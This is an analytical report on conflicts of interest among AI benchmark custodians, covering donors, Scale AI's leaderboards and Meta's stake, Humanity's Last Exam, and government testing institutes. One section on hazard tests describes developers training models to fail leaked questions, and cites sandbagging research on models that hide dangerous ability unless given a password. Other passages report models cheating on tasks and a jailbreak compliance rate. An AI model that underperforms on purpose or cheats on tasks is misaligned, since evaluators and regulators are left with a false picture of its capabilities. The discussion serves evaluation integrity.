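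METR discloses whether a company took part in a test. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks the assessments of GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as partnerships, and those of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as having no company involvement. Assessments without company involvement are possible because anyone can test a model once it has been released. A developer's influence over an evaluator is therefore strongest before release, when a bad result could still change the company's plans.

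Some evaluators refuse payment, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge, as they do in more established industries. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, generally asks for a fair market price. It refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome, and it does not accept grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

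Charging a developer a fee lets an evaluator cover its costs without looking for philanthropists. A fee also has a defined purpose, whereas a gift or free credits can create a vague sense of obligation. But the developer decides whom to hire next time, so an evaluator can have a financial reason to please it even if no single payment depends on the result. METR has been able to avoid that incentive because donors gave it $71 million, which few evaluators could count on.

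### Ties through donors, founders and staff

Custodians that refuse developers' money can still have financial ties to them through philanthropists who invest in AI companies. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the other participants. All three have links to the custodians. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025 and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported Epoch AI and recommended grants to METR. Schmidt, a former head of Google, co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has funded Epoch AI, METR and the ARC Prize Foundation.

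Nearly all of Epoch AI's listed grants thus come from sources whose main donors invested in Anthropic at some point. The 2021 announcement doesn't show what any of them owns now. There is no evidence that any of them tried to influence a score, and a grantmaker's staff stand between Moskovitz's investments and Epoch AI's tests. Any bias from this tie would favour Anthropic, while the FrontierMath contract gave OpenAI an advantage, but the two wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

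METR's rule on donations deals with only part of this problem. As METR states it in *Why donate?*, the rule excludes a small gift from a junior engineer at Anthropic but doesn't obviously exclude a large one from a foundation whose founder owns part of the company.

The ARC Prize Foundation has no such rule on its donation page. The page lists $5,000 from Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, and $20,000 from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These sums are too small to create much dependence.

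The foundation has a stronger tie to Ndea, an AI lab that the foundation's founders, Chollet and Knoop, also started. Ndea is looking for a route to general intelligence that doesn't rely on making today's models ever larger. Low scores for the big developers' models would help Ndea convince recruits and investors that such a route is needed, so this tie creates the opposite incentive to Google's donation.

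There is little sign that Chollet's role at Ndea has affected the results. He published the first version of ARC years before starting the company, and the foundation has reported scores above 95% for models from large developers. If Ndea had any influence, it would be on what the next benchmark tests, since the foundation deliberately looks for problems that people can solve and current models can't. Almost any such choice could be defended on scientific grounds, so bias there would be very hard to detect.

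According to the 2024 tax return, an outside party paid Kamradt for working full-time as the foundation's president. The return doesn't name the party, which makes it difficult to assess whether this tie affects the foundation's independence. It describes the party as "unrelated", but that term concerns legal and financial links with the foundation, so the party could still have an interest in AI.

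Staff can also leave a custodian to do business with developers. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had spoken for Epoch AI in the FrontierMath dispute, left with two colleagues to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI agents. Developers are the natural customers for these environments. Mechanize's first investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

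Anyone who expects to sell to AI developers, or to work for them, has a reason to stay on good terms with them before leaving an evaluator, though nothing suggests that Besiroglu treated OpenAI or Google differently while planning the company. Departing staff also keep whatever they remember of a private test set. A confidentiality agreement can forbid them to share questions, but it can hardly stop them from knowing which kinds of problems are difficult for models, and that knowledge is valuable to a company that designs training tasks.

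### Prize contests and their hosts

In some prize contests, such as the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, one organization puts up the money while another holds the hidden questions. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, set up the prize in 2023 with $10 million to encourage openly shared AI models that can solve olympiad problems. XTX uses machine learning in its trading but doesn't sell language models, so it has no product to promote in the contest.

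However, the contests run on Google's Kaggle, as does the ARC Prize. A sponsor from outside the industry can remove the financial conflict of interest and still leave the questions with a company that builds models. The risk to the contests is limited because most entrants are independent teams rather than Google's direct rivals. Reusing the hidden questions to compare commercial models would be riskier, because Google would own both the platform that stored the questions and one of the models being tested.

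Google donates to the ARC Prize Foundation, hosts its contest through Kaggle, and develops models that the foundation tests. The foundation discloses the donation and promises that sponsors get no access to private tasks. In Google's case, that promise depends on Kaggle not sharing the tasks with the rest of the company, which the foundation's own policy cannot guarantee.

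## Companies that rank their own customers' models

A company can pay for its tests out of its other business instead of looking for donors. But if that business sells to AI developers, the company is ranking its own customers. The main example is Scale AI, founded in 2016, which hires many contractors to write, label and grade the examples that developers train their models on. In May 2024 it began ranking the models as well.

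### The 2024 leaderboards

Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) opened with four leaderboards, for coding, instruction following, Spanish and mathematics. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, they covered 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and used private datasets of about 1,000 examples. For coding, instruction following and Spanish, pairs of models answered prompts in batches of 50, and human graders recorded which answer was better and by how much. SEAL turned these judgments into a ranking with a version of Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player gains points by beating opponents. For mathematics, it counted correct answers to primary-school problems.

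In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale AI promised that its private datasets "can't be gamed" and that the rankings would "maintain neutrality and integrity". Graders had to pass interviews and practice tasks with known answers. By default, SEAL would rank a developer's model only the first time that developer received the prompts. If a major launch justified an exception, the new model would appear greyed out, with a warning.

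This first-exposure rule is stricter than the ARC Prize Foundation's reliance on zero data retention because it protects the ranking even if the developer keeps every prompt. It is also expensive, because it requires new questions whenever a developer releases a new model.

These precautions guard against cheating by developers, but they don't address Scale AI's own interests. Scale AI funded and designed the leaderboards, though it planned to ask outside organizations to help review the work. In the same announcement, it launched Scale Evaluation, a product that helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their models. When a leaderboard shows that models are bad at a skill, it also advertises the data that would teach them that skill. Scale AI therefore had a commercial reason to prefer some tests to others, even if it graded them all fairly.

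OpenAI was a Scale AI customer, and its models came first on three of Scale's first four leaderboards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024). This is weak evidence of favouritism, because some of the leads were narrow, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came first in mathematics, and Google and Meta were also customers who could have withdrawn their business.

### A simulation of two data companies

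Graders can favour a customer without meaning to, even if nobody leaks a question or breaks a rule. Suppose a data company's experts like a certain style of answer and write training examples in that style. A customer's model learns it, and the same experts later prefer that model's answers in a blind comparison.

ICLR Blogposts tested this idea by having GPT-4o stand in for one data company (Company Alpha) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for another (Company Beta). The researchers chose them because their Chatbot Arena ratings were nearly equal. Both wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained Model A on GPT-4o's answers and Model B on Claude's, then gave both models 805 new prompts and asked GPT-4o and Claude to pick the better response to each.

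| Judge | Preferred Model A | Preferred Model B | Elo of Model A | Elo of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (trained Model A) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude (trained Model B) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

Model A led Model B by 7 Elo points when GPT-4o was the judge, but trailed it by 81 when Claude was. Changing the judge moved each model's rating by about 44 points, more than the leads of 5 to 20 points that developers have boasted about on social media.

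The researchers also calculated a "self-bias" for each judge. They took the votes a judge gave to the model trained on its answers, subtracted the votes the other judge gave that model, and divided by the sum of the two:

- GPT-4o: (407 − 314) / (407 + 314) = 93 / 721 = 12.9%
- Claude: (489 − 396) / (489 + 396) = 93 / 885 = 10.5%

They concluded that both judges were biased, and that the biases might differ in size because the two judges evaluate answers differently. But both results reflect the same 93-vote difference. Each judge cast 803 votes, so if GPT-4o gave Model A 93 more votes than Claude did, it had to give Model B 93 fewer. The percentages differ only because Model B got more votes overall, which makes its denominator larger.

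The judges really did disagree. Their results were 11.6 percentage points apart, whereas chance would typically have separated them by about 2.5 points if they had the same preferences. The experiment can't show which judge was biased. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o judged them fairly and Claude favoured Model B, which it had helped train, by about 11 points. If Model B deserved 61% of the votes, Claude was fair and GPT-4o favoured Model A. Both judges could also have been somewhat biased. A third judge with no connection to either model, ideally a panel of people, would have helped to settle this.

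The effect is probably smaller at real data companies than in this simulation. The simulation used one language model in place of a company's many graders, who disagree with each other, so some of their preferences will cancel out. Models A and B also got all their extra training from one source, whereas large developers buy data from several companies and make some themselves. But the simulated companies acted in good faith and kept their test formats secret from their customers. A real company might not, which could make the effect larger.

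A more direct demonstration came in April 2026, when Scale AI's research division, Scale Labs, described training an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 3,000 samples from the company's dataset for teaching models to use software tools. The model then did significantly better on MCP Atlas, Scale AI's test of tool use. The improvement may well be a real gain in skill, but a customer reading this would learn that buying Scale AI's data can raise its model's position on Scale AI's leaderboard.

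### Meta's stake

In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake. The deal valued the company at about $29 billion, up from the $14 billion reported by Fortune (2024) in November 2024. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's new "superintelligence" unit, and other employees expected to follow.

Some of Scale AI's largest customers left after its deal with Meta. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale AI, and Google reportedly planned to do the same (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). OpenAI said that it had started winding the work down before the deal, that Scale AI supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that it needed more specialized expertise. This may be true, but only a week earlier OpenAI's chief financial officer had signalled that the company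 intended to keep working with Scale AI.

Other developers worried that Meta would learn about their unreleased models through the data they ordered. Scale AI promised to remain independent and safeguard its customers' data, though it declined to comment to Metz on OpenAI's departure. Its promise about customers' data doesn't obviously cover the private test questions, which belong to Scale AI. The first-exposure rule addresses prompts that reach a developer through its servers, but a part-owner could learn about the questions in other ways, such as from former employees who wrote them.

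The deal also made the conflict of interest one-sided. In 2024 Scale AI had several big customers and a reason to be lenient with all of them. After June 2025 one of the developers it ranked owned part of the company, and it had less commercial reason, or none, to please OpenAI and Google.

### Who runs the leaderboards now

Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research, announced the first "SEAL Models of the Year" awards in December 2025. Three months later, *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) presented a larger research division that would extend SEAL's work. Scale Labs also studies post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's behaviour. At least three of its researchers, including Liu, co-wrote both SWE Atlas, one of its ranked coding tests, and a paper on using scoring rubrics to train models.

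The people who decide what a good answer looks like work at a company that sells training data, and they also study how to teach models to produce such answers. It is normal for researchers to work on both testing and training, and those who understand training often write better tests.

Scale AI also keeps less of its testing private than it used to. An older version of its *Leaderboards* advertised "Expert-Driven Private Evaluations", while the current Scale Labs page describes a combination of private and open-source datasets. The company has moved the original coding, mathematics, Spanish and instruction-following rankings to a section called "Legacy".

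| Test | Private part | Does Scale AI publish scores on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original SEAL leaderboards | Whole datasets | Yes, but the rankings are now in the legacy section |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Two held-out sets | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 276 tasks from start-ups' own code | Yes, on a separate leaderboard |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 858 tasks from public code | No |
| PRBench | None | Not applicable |

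SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can do long programming tasks. For one of its private sets, Scale AI partnered with 18 start-ups to obtain code that had never been online for anyone to train on. The larger held-out set is for later analysis and internal use, according to Scale Labs. Scale AI can use it to check whether a model has overfitted to the 731 public tasks, but outsiders don't see the result. The newer version on the current front page, SWE-Bench Pro V2, uses public code, and Claude Opus 5 has already scored 99.4% on it.

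Scale Labs still has a rule that a model can be ranked only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Yet the SWE Atlas rankings include both Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Either the rule now applies only to private datasets, or Scale AI grants exceptions fairly freely.

### How Meta's models rank

In late 2026, Meta's models led at least five of the 19 rankings on Scale Labs' front page. Anthropic's also led at least five, OpenAI's four and Google's three. Meta's margins varied a great deal:

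| Test | Best Meta model | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|
| DistressBench (supporting people in a crisis) | 88.4 | 80.6 or lower |
| HiL-Bench (noticing and asking for missing information) | 79.7 | 65.3 |
| MCP Atlas (using software tools) | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| PRBench Finance | 59.5 | 55.0 or lower |
| PRBench Legal | 61.2 | 58.8 |

Meta's lead on MCP Atlas is well within the margin of error, while its lead on HiL-Bench is very large. No Meta model was in the top three on any of the coding leaderboards.

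Meta's models are strong on outside tests too. On 2 September 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 came third on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). A model that ranks third overall could easily come first on a few specialized tests without help.

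The legal ranking is the most informative because anyone can download the test. *PRBench* (2025) presents 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 scoring criteria written by experts. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, checks each answer against the criteria. Its judgments match experts' judgments 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agree.

All six of Meta's Muse models rank in the top 14 in law on the Scale Labs leaderboard, but Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks last, with a score of 24.8. Llama 4 Maverick came out before Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, and Scale AI published PRBench five months after the deal. The model's low score is some evidence that Scale AI didn't design the test to favor its new part-owner.

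Other results in the same ranking are odd. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored 43.1, below OpenAI's much older o3 at 48.6. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about ten points less than Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.2 ran at a lower effort setting. These results suggest that the rubrics reward something besides general ability, perhaps long answers that mention every relevant point. If so, models trained to write such answers will score well. Meta could have learned how to train them from the public rubrics, from data it bought, or from the people it hired from Scale AI. Its competitors could also have used the public rubrics, but they would have found it harder to get similar data and people.

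Nothing in these rankings shows that Scale AI favoured Meta, but the published results can't rule it out on private tests. PRBench is reassuring mainly because it is a public test.

Three months after the Meta deal, Scale AI also launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). The contributors get free access to expensive models in return. In May 2026, the top five models in the ranking were all from Anthropic and OpenAI.

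### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI shares custody of Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with which it designed and funded the exam. The exam has 2,500 public questions, and the organizers kept a private set to check whether models had overfitted to the public ones. After the launch, they collected thousands more submissions and made a second private set from them, as the two organizations and the exam's contributors report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

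The private set of Humanity's Last Exam should allow a better check than the one Epoch AI ran on FrontierMath, because the organizers describe its original questions as equal to the public ones in quality and difficulty. But Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports no private-set scores for any model, so outsiders get no benefit from the set.

The organizers have also begun to use up their held-out questions. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated edition of the exam, that replaced some easy public questions with harder held-out ones. This keeps the public exam difficult for longer. But if the organizers moved the harder private questions, the remaining ones are easier on average. A model would then score higher on the private set than it used to, which could hide overfitting to the original public questions. The organizers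 know which questions they moved, so they could correct for this if they publish the comparison.

The exam's reviewers came from Outlier, the platform Scale AI uses to recruit contractors for its data work. A reviewer who remembers private questions could therefore later write training examples for a developer.

Two of the project's three senior supervisors also have ties to AI developers. Wang now works for Meta. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, advises Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Hendrycks praised SEAL in Scale AI's launch announcement and later, in November 2024, became an adviser to Scale AI too. Fortune reported that he received only $1 a year from xAI and $12 from Scale AI, and held no shares in either.

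Hendrycks removed the financial motive by refusing shares and a real salary, which is more than most advisers do. But an adviser may still want the company to succeed, or may hear about its plans, and xAI's models are among those tested on the exam. Everyone can see the public questions, so neither tie gives xAI or Meta much of an advantage on them. The ties matter more for the private questions, and would matter most if the organizers ever used those questions to accuse a developer of overfitting.

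### Other companies that test models

Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test models rather than produce training data, so they don't have Scale AI's incentive to create demand for a dataset. They still need customers, however, and an evaluator that sells to both model buyers and model developers will sometimes have to disappoint one of them. A bank that pays for advice on which model to buy wants accurate scores, while a developer that pays for private testing wants useful criticism in private and good scores in public.

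Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* states that the company conducts all its evaluations independently. Others can check this claim when the exam is public. But a company that runs tests without developers' help could still earn money from developers, and its finances are harder for outsiders to check.

Vals AI faces another kind of commercial pressure. It published scores for Claude Fable 5 while the ARC Prize Foundation was refusing to accept Anthropic's retention rule. Vals AI uses some public tests, so it may not have exposed any private questions. But a company that sells up-to-date rankings can't easily leave out one of the best models for three months, even for good reasons.

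Gray Swan, a security start-up, ranks models by how often they cheat on tasks. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported on 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A security company can sell more when models look unsafe, so it has a general incentive to report alarming results, though that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's model cheated so rarely.

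Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, a co-founder who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. There is no sign that this affected the ranking, and the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to come from a few generous decisions. Still, anyone comparing 0.8% with 4.1% ought to know about it. Hendrycks also helped found Gray Swan, but according to a profile on YesPress, he gave up his shares in 2024 after critics raised a conflict of interest over a California AI safety bill. That ended his financial interest, which disclosure alone would not have done.

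### What companies can offer

The best argument for companies as custodians is that good tests are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, nearly half of what the ARC Prize Foundation raised in 2024. Its organizers received more than 70,000 attempted questions and had experts review about 13,000 of them. For PRBench, Scale AI recruited 182 professionals in law and finance. The company introduced 15 new benchmarks in 2025, according to Liu (2025), *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*. Few nonprofits could do this, and a company that already has thousands of experts under contract can do it more cheaply than an organization that has to recruit them first.

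Governments have started to rely on this capacity. In November 2026 Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released a test of legal reasoning with 1,860 scenarios based on Singaporean law, and evaluated 19 models on it. Sehwag (2026) argues in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* that governments need ways to assess AI systems independently. Singapore got a detailed test of its own law that no large developer was likely to build, but a large developer owns 49% of Scale AI.

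Scale AI also has a reputation to protect. Its customers employ professional model testers, who would notice if a ranking regularly contradicted their own results. Scale AI has already lost business over fears about Meta and would risk losing more if anyone caught it adjusting scores in Meta's favour. The risk of being caught deters crude manipulation, but it is a weaker deterrent to subtler favouritism, such as in the choice of which skills to test and what the rubrics reward.

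OpenAI's behaviour is some evidence that Scale AI's reputation has survived. Liu notes that OpenAI now recommends Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro in place of an older coding test, although it had stopped buying Scale AI's data and competes with Meta. But OpenAI didn't have to trust Scale AI about the test's quality, because it could read the 731 public tasks itself.

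## Government institutes and the keepers of hazard tests

Scale AI also builds tests for the American government. In October 2026 it released DualChem, a private set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. It worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models. CAISI had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of its published work carries the old name. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and Scale AI ran about 30 models on the questions. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. They usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially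 dangerous.

Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. DualChem is only partly the government's own, since Scale AI built it and Meta owns 49% of Scale AI. There is no sign that Meta has seen the questions. If it saw them, it could benefit in a different way than OpenAI could from FrontierMath, because a developer wants its model to score well in mathematics but may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous chemistry.

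### Why a developer may want a low score

Several large developers have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. Those safeguards cost money, can delay a release, and annoy customers when the model refuses harmless questions. A developer whose model scores low on a hazard test avoids these problems.

The incentive differs by hazard. A high score on a cyberattack test can help sell a model, because people who defend computer systems value a model that is good at finding software flaws. Hardly any legitimate customer wants help with a biological weapon, so a high score on a test of that ability does little to attract buyers.

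A developer with leaked questions from a hazard test can lower a model's score by training it to refuse those questions or get them wrong, without removing the dangerous knowledge, whereas raising a mathematics score with leaked questions requires teaching the model the answers. Developers could easily lower a hazard score this way by accident, because safety teams train models to refuse large collections of dangerous prompts, and a leaked test question would fit naturally into such a collection.

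Suppose all 200 questions in a hazard test have leaked, and the custodian has another 200, equally difficult, that nobody outside has seen. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 50%.

| Model | Correct on leaked questions | Correct on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 108 (54%) | 108 (54%) |
| New version, trained to fail most leaked questions | 40 (20%) | 110 (55%) |
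| New version, trained to fail a few | 92 (46%) | 108 (54%) |

On the leaked questions alone, both new versions look safer than the old one and fall below the limit, but the fresh questions show that neither has lost any ability. In the first case, the deception is obvious because the gap between the leaked and fresh scores is 35 points, or nearly eight standard errors. In the second case, the developer needed to spoil only 16 answers. The gap is 8 points, or 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in nine. To detect an 8-point gap four times in five, the custodian would need about 600 questions of each kind. Using only the fresh score would be simpler, but the custodian would then have to keep writing new questions.

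Fresh questions won't reveal a model's ability if it has learned to underperform on a whole subject. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous topics unless the prompt contained a password. The effect carried over to questions outside the training data. Evaluators can check for hidden ability by briefly training the model on related material, which often restores it, but they need the developer's help if the model is closed.

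Refusals also make test results harder to interpret. A model that refuses fresh questions as reliably as leaked ones has a real safeguard, but a user may find a way around it, so evaluators want to know what the model can do without its safeguards. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Only the developer can grant this valuable access.

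### What the institutes hold and how they reach the models

UK AISI has two private test sets of its own, Chemistry QA and Biology QA, which cover general knowledge, experimental design and laboratory techniques. It reports that experts average 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, so readers can judge roughly how hard the questions are without seeing them. A model first beat the biology experts in 2024, and leading models have since scored far higher than them.

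The UK AI Security Institute published its first broad account of its testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, two years after the institute began. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models but presents aggregated results (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). Aggregation protects the companies' secrets and lets the institute describe where the technology is heading, but it also spares companies unflattering comparisons with their rivals.

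CAISI's held-out material includes PortBench, a programming test it wrote, and private tests it built with universities and other federal agencies. It gets early access to models through agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which uses the centre's original name, announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the government renegotiated the older ones to fit its new priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

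Few of those evaluations are public. The American institute and its British counterpart published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but the American institute's later detailed reports have mostly been about Chinese models. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while it put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) objected to the pause on the grounds that published findings help the whole field.

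The administration also kept its framework for testing new models secret. Fortune (2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished in September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House accepted at least one of their requests, to let developers keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions) during development without government interference.

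There are good reasons to classify a test of cyberattacks, but it is much harder to justify hiding the general procedure from the public when the companies being tested could read it and help shape it. Nothing suggests that those companies saw any test questions. Truong and colleagues proposed that custodians publish a test's design and keep only its content secret.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand access to a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act in order to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. The British and American institutes have no legal right to such access. The Act set the Commission's powers to begin in August 2026. The Office buys much of its technical expertise from outside, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The public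 may not see the results of the Commission's evaluations, because the Act also requires officials to protect companies' confidential information.

### Access as leverage

UK AISI cannot compel a company to do anything. It attributes developers' cooperation to the quality of its tests, which is probably part of the reason. But *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the arrangement rests on goodwill and that changing it would require legislation.

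In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official who said this was "because they're American companies" and that the government wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration later reversed its request. The institute regained access after 17 days.

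The interruption was short, but it showed that UK AISI has to stay on good terms with a foreign government as well as with the developers. If it published a harsh report on an American model just before a release, the government or the developer could respond by delaying the next one. There is no evidence that this has changed any of the institute's findings. The institute wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, which accurately describes its powers and also reassures the companies.

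CAISI is in a stronger position, because a company risks more by refusing to cooperate with the US government than by refusing the British government. But it is also closer to the politicians who might want a particular result.

### What governments want from the results

No developer can cut a government institute's core budget, which is an advantage over many of the nonprofits. But governments also want their own AI industries to succeed. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the government, and says one purpose of its agreements is to understand "the state of international AI competition". UK AISI is a directorate of the science and technology ministry, which also promotes the British technology industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing companies win business, in a market the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion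 a year by 2030. Helping them would give the institute an interest in the success of companies whose work it should be able to criticize.

The EU's position is different because the most advanced models it has to assess are mostly American. If the Commission has a national bias, it is more likely to be too strict with them than too lenient.

Politicians can also choose what an institute measures and who runs it, which gives its director reason to be careful with results they would dislike. In March, NIST (2026) presented a list of tasks that includes testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. According to Tom's Hardware, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

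As Burns's career also illustrates, institutes cannot avoid the problem that most people who know how to test advanced models learned to do so at companies that build them. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and was also the prime minister's AI adviser when the trends report appeared. Staff can usually earn more by going back to a developer. Excluding such people would reduce an institute's conflicts but make its tests worse. A more practical approach is to bar them from testing their former employers' models for a time, and to publish that rule.

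UK AISI also funds research, partly with developers' money. Its Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers working on how to make AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million (21%) of the £27 million available in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project. Its advisers include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and a scientist at Google DeepMind.

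This money doesn't pay for UK AISI's tests, and OpenAI says an outside charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer its grant, so the risk of a biased score is small. But the institute would find it awkward to lose its fund's largest named corporate contribution, and researchers who hope for grants from the institute may hesitate to criticize its tests. The institute has also given money to METR, one of the few organizations with the skills to check its work.

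A government has a strong reason to want accurate test results, because it has to defend its hospitals and power stations against whatever a model can do. Officials are therefore unlikely to deceive themselves in a classified report. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect what they publish and how they describe it.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models are the best place to look for national bias, since they include detailed numbers and the government clearly preferred one outcome. For a September 2025 report, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. When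 CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the same release that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, wrote in a blog post that NIST had found no hidden malicious code and was presenting ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national threat. The high compliance rate is a legitimate finding, but Hartford's criticism of the framing was reasonable. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, but the release gives no comparable figure for US government narratives.

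The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 was more restrained. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models about two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of which it described as held-out: PortBench and the ARC Prize Foundation's semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. These are some of the scores:

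| Test | Questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | CAISI's selection from a university platform | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 60% | 44% | −16 |
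| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Semi-private | 63% | 46% | −17 |

DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher on average than Opus 4.6 on the six public tests that CAISI used, but about 16 points lower on the other three. We would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained on public test questions or very similar material. But the tests also measure different skills, and both models score above 90% in mathematics, which leaves little room for a gap. The two programming tests make the fairest comparison, but even they differ, because PortBench involves translating whole tools from one programming language into another.

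CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On the published scale, an extra 200 points of ability triples the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek 800, so DeepSeek should solve a task about a quarter of the time if Opus solves it half the time.

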